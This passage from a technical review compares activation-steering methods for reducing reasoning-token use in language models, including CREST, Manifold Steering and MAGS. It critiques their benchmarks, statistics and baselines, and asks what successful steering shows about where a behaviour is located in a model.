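| R1-1.5B, AIME 2022–24 | 17.8 (17,034) | 22.2 (14,207) | 24.1 (15,337) | 20.0 (13,388) |
| R1-1.5B, AMC23 | 72.5 (8,951) | 67.5 (8,202) | 70.0 (7,782) | 90.0 (5,584) |
| R1-7B, MATH-500 | 91.6 (4,020) | 91.2 (3,335) | 92.0 (3,619) | 92.4 (2,661) |
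| R1-7B, AIME 2025 | 43.3 (12,139) | 36.7 (11,692) | 41.0 (9,360) | 43.3 (8,083) |
| R1-7B, AIME 2022–24 | 44.4 (13,709) | 42.2 (12,448) | 45.1 (10,314) | 44.4 (9,488) |
| R1-7B, AMC23 | 87.5 (5,912) | 87.5 (4,784) | 75.0 (7,809) | 92.5 (3,937) |

CREST's most dependable result is that it reduces token use, by 21% to 38% across all eight rows. R1-7B solved as many AIME problems as before with 31% to 33% fewer tokens. The largest change is on AMC23, where R1-1.5B's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 90.0% with 37.6% fewer tokens.

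In the R1-1.5B tests, Dynasor was more accurate than CREST on MATH-500 and the older AIME problems. It used fewer tokens on MATH-500 but more on AIME. A much cruder method also did better than CREST on those AIME problems, reaching 24.4% accuracy with 14,157 tokens. It lowers the scores of words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" before the model picks its next token.

CREST used fewer tokens than SEAL in all eight rows and was more accurate in seven. Zhang and colleagues conclude that editing specific heads outperforms global vectors, but the methods also differ in other ways. SEAL adds a difference-in-means vector at one layer, while CREST uses a plain average to rotate the activations of heads in many layers. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Isolating the effect of choosing heads would require applying CREST's rotation to the full hidden state at the same layers, with a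 vector from the same labelled steps.

### Baselines that don't add up

A second table in the same paper gives different figures for R1-1.5B on AIME 2025. In this table, CREST raises accuracy from 17.0% to 20.3%, and the steered model uses 12,393 tokens. In the first table, accuracy rises from 20.0% to 30.0%, and the steered model uses 11,101 tokens. The other results that appear in both tables nearly agree. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the 20.3% figure is correct, Dynasor's 28.0% would be well ahead of CREST at almost the same length.

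The second table also covers larger models, where CREST saves a smaller share of tokens. R1-32B used 15% to 19% fewer tokens on the two AIME sets, and Qwen3-30B used 8.6% fewer on both. On coding problems, Qwen3-30B used almost the same number of tokens, but its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.1%.

Steering raises R1-32B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 32.3% to 40.9%. Zhang and colleagues list this as a gain of 26.6%, which is a relative increase, although the gains in their main table are in percentage points. The starting value seems too low, because it is hard to believe that the 32B model would score below a model about one twentieth its size. Hou and colleagues tested two smaller models from the same family without steering, and R1-1.5B scored 33.3% and R1-7B 48.9%.

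A fault in the prompt or in how answers were extracted seems more likely. For example, if the scoring program often failed to find the unsteered model's answer, CREST may have helped by making the model finish more cleanly. Even with CREST, R1-32B scored eight points below the unsteered R1-7B in the other study. I wouldn't count this result as evidence that steering improves scientific reasoning until someone repeats it with a normal baseline.

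### How much is seven problems worth?

AMC23 has only 40 problems, so a gain of 17.5 points means seven more solved problems, 36 instead of 29. Zhang and colleagues don't report error margins or how many answers they sampled per problem. But all their AMC23 scores are multiples of 2.5 points, as they would be with one answer per problem.

These models choose tokens partly at random, so a second run would give a somewhat different score. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ problems is

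$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.725 \times 0.275 + 0.9 \times 0.1}{40}} \approx 0.085 .$$

That is 8.5 points, so a 95% interval for the gain is about 1 to 34 points. The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

This calculation ignores that both runs used the same problems, so a better test would compare them problem by problem. If CREST solved seven new problems and lost none, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. If it solved eleven new ones and lost four, the figure would be 12%. Both cases give the same scores, and the paper doesn't report which is closer to the truth.

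The AMC23 result could also be a lucky run, since it is one of around twenty accuracy comparisons that Zhang and colleagues report. Suppose CREST's true accuracy on AMC23 were 75%, about what Hou and colleagues reached with their own method on the same model, averaging 16 answers per problem. CREST would then have about a 1.6% chance of solving at least 36 of the 40 problems in one run. If each of the twenty or so comparisons had the same chance of such a lucky run, at least one would occur about 28% of the time, and that result would appear in the abstract.

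An unusually bad unsteered run is a less likely explanation, because Hou and colleagues measured unsteered R1-1.5B at 64.4% on AMC23, lower than the 72.5% in the CREST paper.

The other gains are harder to distinguish from noise. The rise from 20.0% to 30.0% on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30, with a standard error of 11 points. R1-7B's gain on AMC23 is two problems.

CREST could have both raised accuracy and reduced token use on AMC23 by stopping a few answers from repeating themselves endlessly. It uses an average of 3,367 fewer tokens per problem, or about 135,000 fewer over the whole test. If five unsteered answers repeated themselves up to the limit of 32,768 tokens, and CREST turned them into ordinary answers of 5,500 tokens, those five would account for the entire reduction. They might also account for five of the seven extra correct answers. Some answers do reach the limit this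 way, with or without CREST. A list of answer lengths for the 40 problems would show whether CREST shortened reasoning in general or only stopped a few answers from repeating. Zhang and colleagues' length histograms suggest that at least some of the shortening is general.

### Manifold Steering on the same tests

Huang and colleagues tested four R1 models on GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC23 and AIME 2024. The often-quoted 71% reduction in tokens applies only to R1-1.5B on GSM8K, where the average fell from 2,035 tokens to 593. The other three models used 41% to 62% fewer tokens on GSM8K. On AIME 2024, the reductions were only 11% to 22%, presumably because harder problems need more of the reasoning.

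Models steered this way used fewer tokens than with SEAL or Dynasor in all 16 combinations of model and test. Their accuracy matched or exceeded that of the unsteered models in 15 of them. In the other, R1-14B solved one fewer problem on AIME 2024.

CREST and Manifold Steering share two models and two tests:

| Model and test | CREST: accuracy | CREST: tokens saved | Manifold Steering: accuracy | Manifold Steering: tokens saved |
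| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-1.5B, MATH-500 | 84.0 → 84.8 | 25% | 76.4 → 78.6 | 27% |
| R1-1.5B, AMC23 | 72.5 → 90.0 | 38% | 70.0 → 72.5 | 12% |
| R1-7B, MATH-500 | 91.6 → 92.4 | 34% | 88.2 → 88.4 | 41% |
| R1-7B, AMC23 | 87.5 → 92.5 | 33% | 87.5 → 87.5 | 24% |

Manifold Steering saves more on MATH-500 and CREST saves more on AMC23. It would be a mistake to declare a winner from this table, because the experiments differ in several ways:

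| | CREST | Manifold Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest answer allowed | 32,768 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Problems for finding the vectors | 500 from MATH | 100 per set, from OpenMathInstruct-2 |
| Main setting chosen on | AIME 2022–24 | MATH-500 |
| Where the edit applies | Blank lines, about 38% of heads | Every token, every layer |

The length limit probably matters most, because the model more often reaches a shorter limit before it gives an answer. The unsteered R1-1.5B solved 84.0% of MATH-500 in one study and 76.4% in the other. That gap of 38 problems is about three times the standard error and larger than any accuracy gain from steering in the MATH-500 rows.

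The limit also affects how many tokens a method can save. In the example with five repetitive answers, a limit of 32,768 allows an average saving of about 3,400 tokens per problem, while a limit of 16,384 allows only about 1,360. Part of CREST's larger saving on AMC23 could come from this difference. R1-7B seems to hit the limit less often, since its unsteered AMC23 answers averaged almost the same length in both studies (5,912 and 5,871 tokens). Its rows are therefore better for comparison.

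A tight token limit can let shorter reasoning score higher even when the reasoning is no better. Manifold Steering raised R1-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 33.3% to 50.0%, a gain of five problems, and SEAL and Dynasor both raised it to 46.7%. These methods are so different that they are unlikely to have fixed the same weakness in the model's reasoning. R1-8B's unsteered answers averaged 11,278 tokens, so quite a few probably reached the limit, and any method that shortened them would have helped. An unlucky unsteered run would also have inflated all three gains.

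The tuning described earlier favours Manifold Steering on MATH-500, where that method saves more. With respect to tuning, AMC23 is a cleaner test of CREST.

Generating fewer tokens doesn't always take less time. Huang and colleagues measured an average of 1.74 seconds per MATH-500 problem for unsteered R1-7B, 1.37 with SEAL, 1.05 with Manifold Steering and 39.89 with Dynasor. The unsteered figure implies roughly 2,200 tokens per second, so many problems must have been running at once. Huang and colleagues note that Dynasor is poorly suited to parallel processing, which probably explains most of its delay. The delay might be much smaller when running one problem at a time.

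### One rival method, three results

Both papers include SEAL, and so do Hou and colleagues, so it can serve as a rough measure of how far results vary between laboratories. For R1-1.5B on AMC23:

| Study | Unsteered accuracy | Accuracy with SEAL | Tokens saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | 72.5 | 67.5 | 8% |
| Huang and colleagues | 70.0 | 70.0 | 9% |
| Hou and colleagues | 64.4 | 72.5 | 30% |

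SEAL does harm in one study, has no effect on accuracy in another and raises accuracy by eight points in the third. I would trust the third study's accuracy result most because it averages 16 answers per problem. The three studies agree much more closely on MATH-500, which has more than ten times as many problems. SEAL saved 22% to 25% of tokens there and changed accuracy by between −2.4 and +1.4 points.

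Dynasor's results also vary between papers. For R1-1.5B on MATH-500, it saved 41% of tokens and raised accuracy by five points in the CREST paper, but saved 22% and raised accuracy by less than one point in Huang and colleagues' Manifold Steering paper. One reason may be that Huang and colleagues required the model to write out a full solution after Dynasor stopped its reasoning. A full solution is more useful to most people than a bare answer, but it uses more tokens.

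Each group also reports that its own method does best overall. This can happen without any misconduct, because people tune their own method until it works and run other people's with default settings. Still, a difference of a few points between CREST and Manifold Steering would be smaller than the gap between different laboratories' results for SEAL.

### Correcting a head only when it drifts

*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (Li, Guruprasad and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAGS, a method that combines selected heads with a subspace. (This is a different group from the one behind FlowSteer.) MAGS searches the outputs of individual heads for a small "error subspace" and edits a head only when its output strays too far within that subspace.

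The training data are correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. For each problem, Li and colleagues sample up to eight solutions and discard the problem unless they get at least one of each kind. For each head and each problem $i$, they average the head's output $z$ over all tokens of the incorrect solutions and over all tokens of the correct ones, and take the difference:

$$\delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{incorrect}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{correct}} .$$

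Anything that depends only on the problem, such as its topic, is in both averages and cancels. They then stack these differences and use a singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to find the few directions that account for most of them. With these directions as the columns of $U$, and $\mu$ as the head's average output over all correct solutions, the head's score at each token is

$$d = \lVert U^{\top}(z - \mu) \rVert^2 .$$

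The score is the squared distance from the correct average, measured only inside the error subspace. If it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, MAGS changes the head's output to

$$z' = z - \alpha\, U U^{\top}(z - \mu),$$

and otherwise it does nothing. The threshold is a high percentile of the scores that the same head produces in correct solutions.

For example, suppose the error direction is (1, 0), the average output in correct solutions is (2, 4), the threshold is 4 and $\alpha$ is 1. The output (3, 5) has a score of 1, so MAGS leaves it unchanged. The output (5, 4.5) has a score of 9, so MAGS changes it to (2, 4.5). Directional ablation would change it to (0, 4.5), and CREST's formula would change it to about (0, 6.7). MAGS avoids some of the distortions described earlier because it moves the first number to its average in correct solutions and keeps the second number the same.

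The score doesn't depend on which side of the average the output is on, so the output (−1, 4.5) also scores 9 and also becomes (2, 4.5), even though it differs from the average in the direction away from errors. The threshold doesn't fully protect correct solutions either. If it is set at the 95th percentile, 5% of tokens in correct solutions exceed it by definition, so a correct 400-token solution would trigger about 20 corrections.

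The labels are also coarse. A solution that goes wrong only in its last line is labeled incorrect from the first token, so the "incorrect" average includes a good deal of sound reasoning.

### Can single heads detect errors?

To test whether the score detects errors, Li and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model not trained for long reasoning. They built the subspaces from 70% of a set of maths problems and tested them on the other 30%, in all the heads of four layers. For each solution, they took the highest score a head reached at any token.

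Li and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect solution has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. AUROC is 0.5 for a detector that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. They mark the few heads above 0.65 and conclude that the drift towards errors is localised.

An AUROC of 0.65 is a weak signal, because a head with that AUROC misranks about one in three pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Solution length may also explain part of the signal. A long solution has more tokens, so its highest score will tend to exceed that of a short one. If incorrect solutions are longer on average, a head could pass 0.65 without any information about errors. Li and colleagues don't report how well length alone predicts whether a solution is correct. They choose heads for steering by average score instead of highest score, which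 should reduce the problem.

### MAGS against a head method and a hidden-state method

Li and colleagues compare MAGS with two steering methods that always apply the same kind of edit. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), originally developed to make models more truthful, adds a fixed vector from a linear probe to the outputs of selected heads. Li and colleagues tried it with 24, 48 and 96 heads. Angular Steering rotates the hidden state in a fixed plane. For this experiment, both methods used correct and incorrect solutions as their two sets of examples.

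So this experiment does run head-based and hidden-state methods on the same models and problems. These are the percentages of maths problems (MATH-500) and programming problems (HumanEval) solved by the Llama model and by Gemma-4-E4b-it:

| Method | What it edits | Llama, MATH-500 | Gemma, MATH-500 | Llama, HumanEval | Gemma, HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | Nothing | 47.8 | 61.4 | 56.1 | 56.0 |
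| ITI | Heads, always | 49.8 | 64.6 | 57.3 | 46.3 |
| Angular Steering | Hidden state, always | 50.6 | 56.6 | 59.1 | 51.8 |
| MAGS | Heads, past a threshold | 53.0 | 64.8 | 60.4 | 60.4 |

MAGS has the highest score in every column. Neither ITI nor Angular Steering consistently beats the other, so these results show no general advantage for steering heads over steering the hidden state, or the reverse. MAGS differs from ITI in using a subspace, a reference point and a threshold, and the experiment doesn't show which of these helps. Running MAGS with the threshold at zero would be a simple first step toward finding out. Applying the same thresholded correction to the full hidden state would test whether the correction needs to be applied to heads.

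The margins are modest. On Llama, the 5.2-point gain on MATH-500 amounts to 26 problems. If the runs are independent, its standard error is about 3.2 points and its 95% interval runs from about −1 to +11. MAGS's lead over Angular Steering is 12 problems, less than one standard error. A problem-by-problem comparison might give narrower intervals, but Li and colleagues report a separate interval for each method.

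They also chose the settings on MATH-500 itself. They tried six settings for MAGS, nine for ITI and twelve for Angular Steering, and the table above contains the best score for each. At strengths of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, MAGS with three heads reached 50.2%, 49.8% and 49.2%, none of which is higher than the best score from the other two methods. It reached 53.0% only at full strength. The method gives no reason to expect accuracy to fall slightly and then jump, so some of that jump may be luck.

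Li and colleagues stress that MAGS is much less sensitive to its settings than ITI, which fell as low as 21.4%, and Angular Steering, which fell as low as 20.6%. That comparison is a little unfair because the range for Angular Steering covers a full circle, including rotations that deliberately point the wrong way, while MAGS cannot move a head's output past the correct average.

Steering one head worked as well as steering three, with both scoring 49.2% at one strength and 53.0% at the other. If a single head out of the model's 1,024 can prevent 26 errors in 500 problems, that would be a striking case of localisation. But the identical scores also suggest that the second and third heads rarely crossed their thresholds, or had no effect when they did. Without testing the same correction in a randomly chosen head, we can't tell whether this head is special, because a small disturbance anywhere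 changes some answers and the best of several settings will usually look like an improvement.

The MAGS results reveal little about verification or backtracking, because Li and colleagues didn't count either behaviour and a model could make fewer errors without checking anything. They did use one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, but for writing chemical formulas, where MAGS raised the share of valid molecules from 50.4% to 54.8% and ITI raised it to 57.8%.

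### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A comparison of CREST with Manifold Steering should use the same models, problems, prompts, length limit and sampling settings for both methods, and the same amount of tuning on problems that aren't in the test. Detecting a difference of 3 points at an accuracy of around 75% requires roughly 1,700 answers per method, which is over 40 per problem on AMC23 or four per problem on MATH-500.

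Vitenko's study comes closest to this standard. It compares VERS with several other methods on 400 MATH problems that were not used to choose the steering vector. Qwen3-1.7B generates four answers per problem. One of the methods, DEER, prompts the model for a trial answer at each "Wait" and stops the reasoning if the model is confident in that answer. The study includes the tokens used for trial answers in its counts.

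| Method | Tokens saved | Accuracy change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VERS, full strength | 32.2% | −3.1 |
| VERS, half strength | 29.8% | −1.6 |
| SEAL, tuned | 18.6% | −1.8 |
| Ban on doubt words where VERS would steer | 24.8% | −2.6 |
| Ban on doubt words everywhere | 30.5% | −5.1 |
| DEER | 37.6% | −2.9 |

Every method lowered accuracy somewhat here. On 128 competition problems, with eight answers each, every method again scored below the unsteered model, though a few of the losses were within the margin of error. SEAL lost 4.3 points and saved only 3.7% of tokens. The CREST and Manifold Steering papers, by contrast, reported accuracy gains on competition problems. The models differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but I would expect some of those gains to shrink with more samples and a higher length limit.

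Vitenko uses SEAL as a stand-in for Manifold Steering, arguing that the two are similar. Hou and colleagues compare their method with five others, but not with CREST or Manifold Steering. Li and colleagues describe CREST but don't run it.

A fair comparison should also include a prompt that simply asks the model to be brief. On GSM8K, such a prompt cut Qwen3-1.7B's token use by 34.9%, about eleven points less than VERS did, with almost no change in accuracy. The prompt that Hou and colleagues tried cut R1-1.5B's token use on GSM8K by 61% but lowered accuracy by five points. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues compare their methods with such a prompt, so we don't know how much of their savings a prompt alone could achieve.

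Even with all this in place, the experiment would compare two complete methods. To isolate the difference between heads and directions, the experimenter would also have to use the same labelled steps for both, edit at the same tokens, and match the average size of the change in the hidden state. The most useful result would be a curve for each method showing accuracy at every level of token saving, because a method can always look more accurate by steering less. A second curve should show how often the model still verifies and backtracks. Two methods could both save 30% of tokens with the same benchmark score, even if one removes checks and the other shortens every step.

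## What can successful steering prove about where a behaviour is located?

Successful steering shows that a model responds to an edit at a particular place, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour there. Editing an attention head and editing the residual stream can even be the same intervention, in which case no behavioural result could favour the claim that the behaviour is located in particular heads over the claim that it depends on a direction in the residual stream. Few researchers have run the experiments needed to separate these claims in reasoning models.

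### One edit, two descriptions

CREST and Manifold Steering edit different things, but later layers receive both edits as a change to the residual stream. Suppose an experimenter removes the direction $\hat{v}$ from a head's output $z$. The head's contribution to the stream changes by

$$\Delta a = -(\hat{v}^{\top} z)\, W_O \hat{v} .$$

The output matrix $W_O$ stays the same while the model runs, so $W_O\hat{v}$ is a fixed direction in the stream. Only the amount varies from token to token, and it depends on this head alone. Let $\hat{u}$ be $W_O\hat{v}$ scaled to length 1. Ablating $\hat{u}$ from the hidden state $h$ gives

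$$\Delta h = -(\hat{u}^{\top} h)\,\hat{u} .$$

This edit has the same direction, but its size depends on everything that all components so far have written along $\hat{u}$.

In the following example, heads A and B write to a two-dimensional stream, and $\hat{u}$ is (1, 0). The head edit removes whatever head A writes along $\hat{u}$.

| Head A | Head B | Everything else | Stream, unedited | After editing head A | After ablating the stream |
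| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 4) | (3, 7) | (0, 7) | (0, 7) |
| (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 4) | (5, 7) | (2, 7) | (0, 7) |
| (3, 1) | (−3, 2) | (0, 4) | (0, 7) | (−3, 7) | (0, 7) |

Suppose head A writes 3 along $\hat{u}$ and nothing else writes along it. Removing that output from head A then produces the same residual stream as ablating $\hat{u}$ from the stream, so every later layer computes the same thing. The behaviour therefore depends on both the head and the direction. If head B also writes 2, editing head A removes only three fifths of the total. If head B instead writes −3, the two outputs cancel, so ablating $\hat{u}$ from the stream does nothing, while editing head A has a large effect.

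The kind of edit doesn't separate the claims either, since ablation and rotation are as closely related as Vu and Nguyen show.

Removing one direction from different sets of components does separate them. The table gives the expected drop in backtracking, where $\hat{u}$ is a candidate backtracking direction and the chosen heads are, for example, CREST's top 24.

| Edit | A few heads write the direction | Many heads write the direction | A few heads matter but share no direction |
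| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove $\hat{u}$ from the chosen heads only | Large | Small | Small |
| Remove $\hat{u}$ from all the other heads | Small | Large | Small |
| Remove $\hat{u}$ from all heads | Large | Large | Small |
| Switch off the chosen heads | Large | Small | Large |
| Switch them off, but put back what they wrote along $\hat{u}$ | Small | Small | Large |

If removing $\hat{u}$ from the output of all heads has little effect but removing it from the whole residual stream has a large one, MLPs are probably writing $\hat{u}$ to the stream. These experiments should use plain ablation, because CREST's rescaling also enlarges the rest of each head's output. They should also remove $\hat{u}$ after $W_O$, as ThinkEdit does, because other parts of a head's output can contribute to the same direction.

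Published experiments cover only some rows of this table, in different models and for different behaviours. ThinkEdit removed a reasoning-length direction from a few chosen heads, and Lee and colleagues switched off selected heads in a Countdown model. Nobody seems to have run all the experiments in the table for verification or backtracking in a general reasoning model.

### Editing can work in the wrong place

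The best-known mismatch between editing and location comes from research on factual knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could recall. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gave the answer. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring MLP layers and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Separately, they replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, which makes a small change to one MLP's weights.

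ROME did not work best in the layers that carry the fact. At layer 6, the method's default, the correlation between how strongly the layer carried a fact and how successfully ROME edited it was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding information about where each fact was located raised this to only 94.8%.

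Those percentages are partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for anything else to explain. But scores this high can also mislead, because a researcher who had tried only layer 13 would have seen an excellent result and might have concluded that the model stored its facts there.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has built up over five or ten other layers. They also tried strengthening facts, and erasing them, which is closer to suppressing a behaviour. Across all variants and editing methods, location explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in how well the edits worked.

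They think their method of locating facts shows where the model carries a piece of information, while editing shows where it is best to intervene, so they don't conclude that the method is wrong. Their experiments also used short factual sentences and changed weights instead of activations.

Activation steering may track location more closely. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses function vectors, which are averages of head outputs from prompts that demonstrate a task, such as forming the past tense. It reports that the best layers for adding these vectors overlap substantially with the layers where transplanted activations restore the task. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) finds something similar in models that generate sound, where activation steering worked better when restricted to layers that a transplant experiment had identified. A method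 that changes weights got worse under the same restriction, losing 21% and 25% on the main measure in two tests.

These results concern whole layers, so they can't show which heads within a layer matter. CREST's smallest model has 12 heads per layer. The best layer for steering also varies between models. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), it lies 35% to 52% of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. Within Llama 2, it varies slightly with the behaviour.

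### Routes that the model normally leaves idle

An edit can also create the expected behaviour through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrate this with a tiny network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output, and because the second is always 0, the output comes entirely from the third.

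With an input of 1, the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. Suppose we transplant the second run's activation into the first, but only along the diagonal between the first two numbers. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit reproduces the second run's output without transplanting the signal, since the third number, which carries it, is still 1. It uses a difference in the first number, which the output ignores, to activate the second, which is otherwise idle.

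Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. Given a prompt in which Mary and John went to a store and John gave something to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". They searched for directions that carry the order of the names, then transplanted activations between prompts with opposite orders. The table shows how far this reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model favours the wrong name on average.

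| What they transplanted | Inside the layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, transplanting one direction had a large effect, but transplanting the whole activation, which contains that direction, slightly helped the model. The MLP therefore doesn't seem to pass on the order of the names in normal use. After replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, the researchers still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. In the residual stream, all three transplants worked.

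This may also explain the results on editing facts. Makelov and colleagues show that ROME's edits are nearly equivalent to edits along a single direction of this kind, so they can succeed in layers that don't store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for disconnected parts also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, the third number obviously carries the signal, but part of its direction cancels out in the output, because raising the third number by 2 and lowering the second by 1 changes nothing. Removing this part leaves only 20% of the effect, so the transplant moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. Wu and colleagues consider such cases facts about how networks distribute information, not illusions. They also note that the MLP direction changed the model's actual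 answer in at most 4.2% of cases.

Makelov and colleagues had anticipated that last point, arguing that three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer. The reply shows that the test for disconnected parts is unreliable by itself. It is less convincing about the comparison with the whole activation, because transplanting all of a layer's activity should have some effect if that layer normally transmits the order of the names.

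Disconnected directions are probably not the main risk for steering reasoning. The MLP in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 hidden activations to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations can't affect the MLP's output. A head in CREST's smallest model maps 128 activations to 1,536 dimensions, so $W_O$ need not discard any of them. Manifold Steering edits the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider safer because all the information for a token passes through it. Either method could still push the stream into a state the model never reaches by itself.

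### Does the model treat the edit as its own state?

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* provides a more direct test. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained 7B models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the model's activations at one written state, without changing the text, and checked whether the model applied the next move to the flipped state.

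In versions of the task based on the mathematical groups $Q_8$ and $D_8$, the model's next state matched the edit in 80% and 91% of cases, respectively, compared with about 2% for edits in random subspaces of the same dimension. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed with it. The edit had therefore given the model a state to work from and hadn't just pushed it towards a particular answer.

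The researchers then looked for the components that carried the edited bit forward. The edit needed only one dimension in $Q_8$ and two in $D_8$. In $Q_8$, blocking one attention link in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. In $D_8$, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and blocking four links together removed 68.7%. Both of these closely related tasks support the direction claim, but only $Q_8$ strongly supports the localisation claim. Finding a compact direction for backtracking would therefore not imply that only a few heads handle it.

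Ordinary steering vectors did worse on a related test. Shih and colleagues used function vectors to steer Qwen to put verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish. In Qwen, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change and achieved 54% of the effect of transplanting the activations of all remaining layers from a correct prompt. In Llama, they were 26 times as long and achieved 82%. When scaled down to the size of a natural change, the vectors had almost no effect.

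Transplanting the natural activation at one layer also had less than 2% of the full effect. A vector can therefore steer well without recreating the state the model would normally be in at that layer. The vectors may still be related to the natural signal, which could be spread over several layers. The researchers chose these two settings because steering worked well there, so the settings may not be typical.

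A similar test could work for backtracking. If steering makes the model represent its last approach as having failed, the next step should abandon that particular approach. For example, after an attempt that starts from 7 × 8, the steered model should try something that doesn't. If steering only makes "Wait" more likely, the model may write the word and then repeat the same attempt. The experimenter should also compare the size of the change steering makes to the hidden state with the change that occurs naturally when the unsteered model begins to backtrack.

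### Compensation after removal

Removal experiments can fail in the opposite way, by making an important component look unimportant. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer in a language model, another layer often compensated.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this for individual heads. If a head directly adds 2 to the score of the next word and removing it lowers the score by only 1.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.8. This repair is common but incomplete. It occurs even for heads in the last layer, where no other heads or MLPs come after them and only the final normalisation could compensate, by rescaling the hidden state after the head's contribution is gone.

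Compensation needn't involve a backup mechanism. *Copy Suppression* (2023) returns to the name task in GPT-2 small and removes three heads that copy the correct name into the answer. For each later component $c$, it compares the contribution to the correct answer before removal, $x_c$, with the contribution afterwards, $y_c$. The component's share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)} .$$

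Two heads that normally lower the correct name's score account for 39% of the repair. They lower it less when the signal for that name is weaker, which offsets part of the loss.

Directions raise a similar problem, because ablating one can leave the same information elsewhere in the hidden state. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026) is "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". For example, the first two numbers of a hidden state might both rise before backtracking, while a probe relies on only the first. Ablating the first would leave the second available to later layers. Training a new probe after the ablation can check for this. If the new probe still predicts backtracking, the ablation hasn't removed the information.

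Compensation only weakens negative results. If removing 24 heads reduces backtracking far more than removing comparable heads does, compensation can't explain the difference.

Reasoning models can also compensate by writing more. The 14B model in Lee and colleagues' Countdown experiment often rejected a correct solution and then corrected itself a few words later. This would count as a failure to verify if the experimenter measured only the next word, but the final answer might show no effect. An experimenter should therefore record both, and apply the repair formula at the point where the model would normally begin a check.

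### Reading is not using

CREST uses probes to decide which heads to edit, so any doubt about the probes also applies to the choice of heads. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe could score well by learning the task itself instead of finding the answer in the model. They proposed training a second probe on an arbitrary task for comparison. When testing probes for grammatical categories, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. They called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity, and found that it was generally higher for linear probes than for more complex ones.

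CREST would need a control of this kind. Shuffling the labels step by step would reveal little, because a probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 50% on unseen steps, however well it memorises. A better control would assign a random label to each opening word, so that every step beginning with "So" might be labelled 1 and every step beginning with "Now" labelled 0. If a head's probe could learn those labels with 80% accuracy, 85% accuracy on CREST's labels would be weak evidence that the probe detects reasoning.

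*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on control tasks fell substantially when the probe was applied to a model with random weights. This calls into question the assumption that control accuracy depends on the probe alone, since it also depends on the model's activations. Selectivity is therefore a useful warning sign but not a clean measure of what a model represents.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to chains of thought, where a probe could succeed by detecting only a step's position, as CREST's probe might. It shuffles labels only among states at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use position but nothing else.

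All 50 probes in the study's main analysis were better than this control at distinguishing states that lead to recovery from states that lead to failure. The average AUROC gap was large, at 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

*Excess Separability* (2026), a study of whether models have seen test questions during training, adds the requirement that a probe outperform the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets of texts. CREST can't meet this requirement with its present labels, because they are defined by the ten keywords. A program that searches each step for those keywords would be 100% accurate, so no probe could do better.

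A probe that passes every control still doesn't show that the model uses the information. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present, because the model could store it in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

### Building the missing controls

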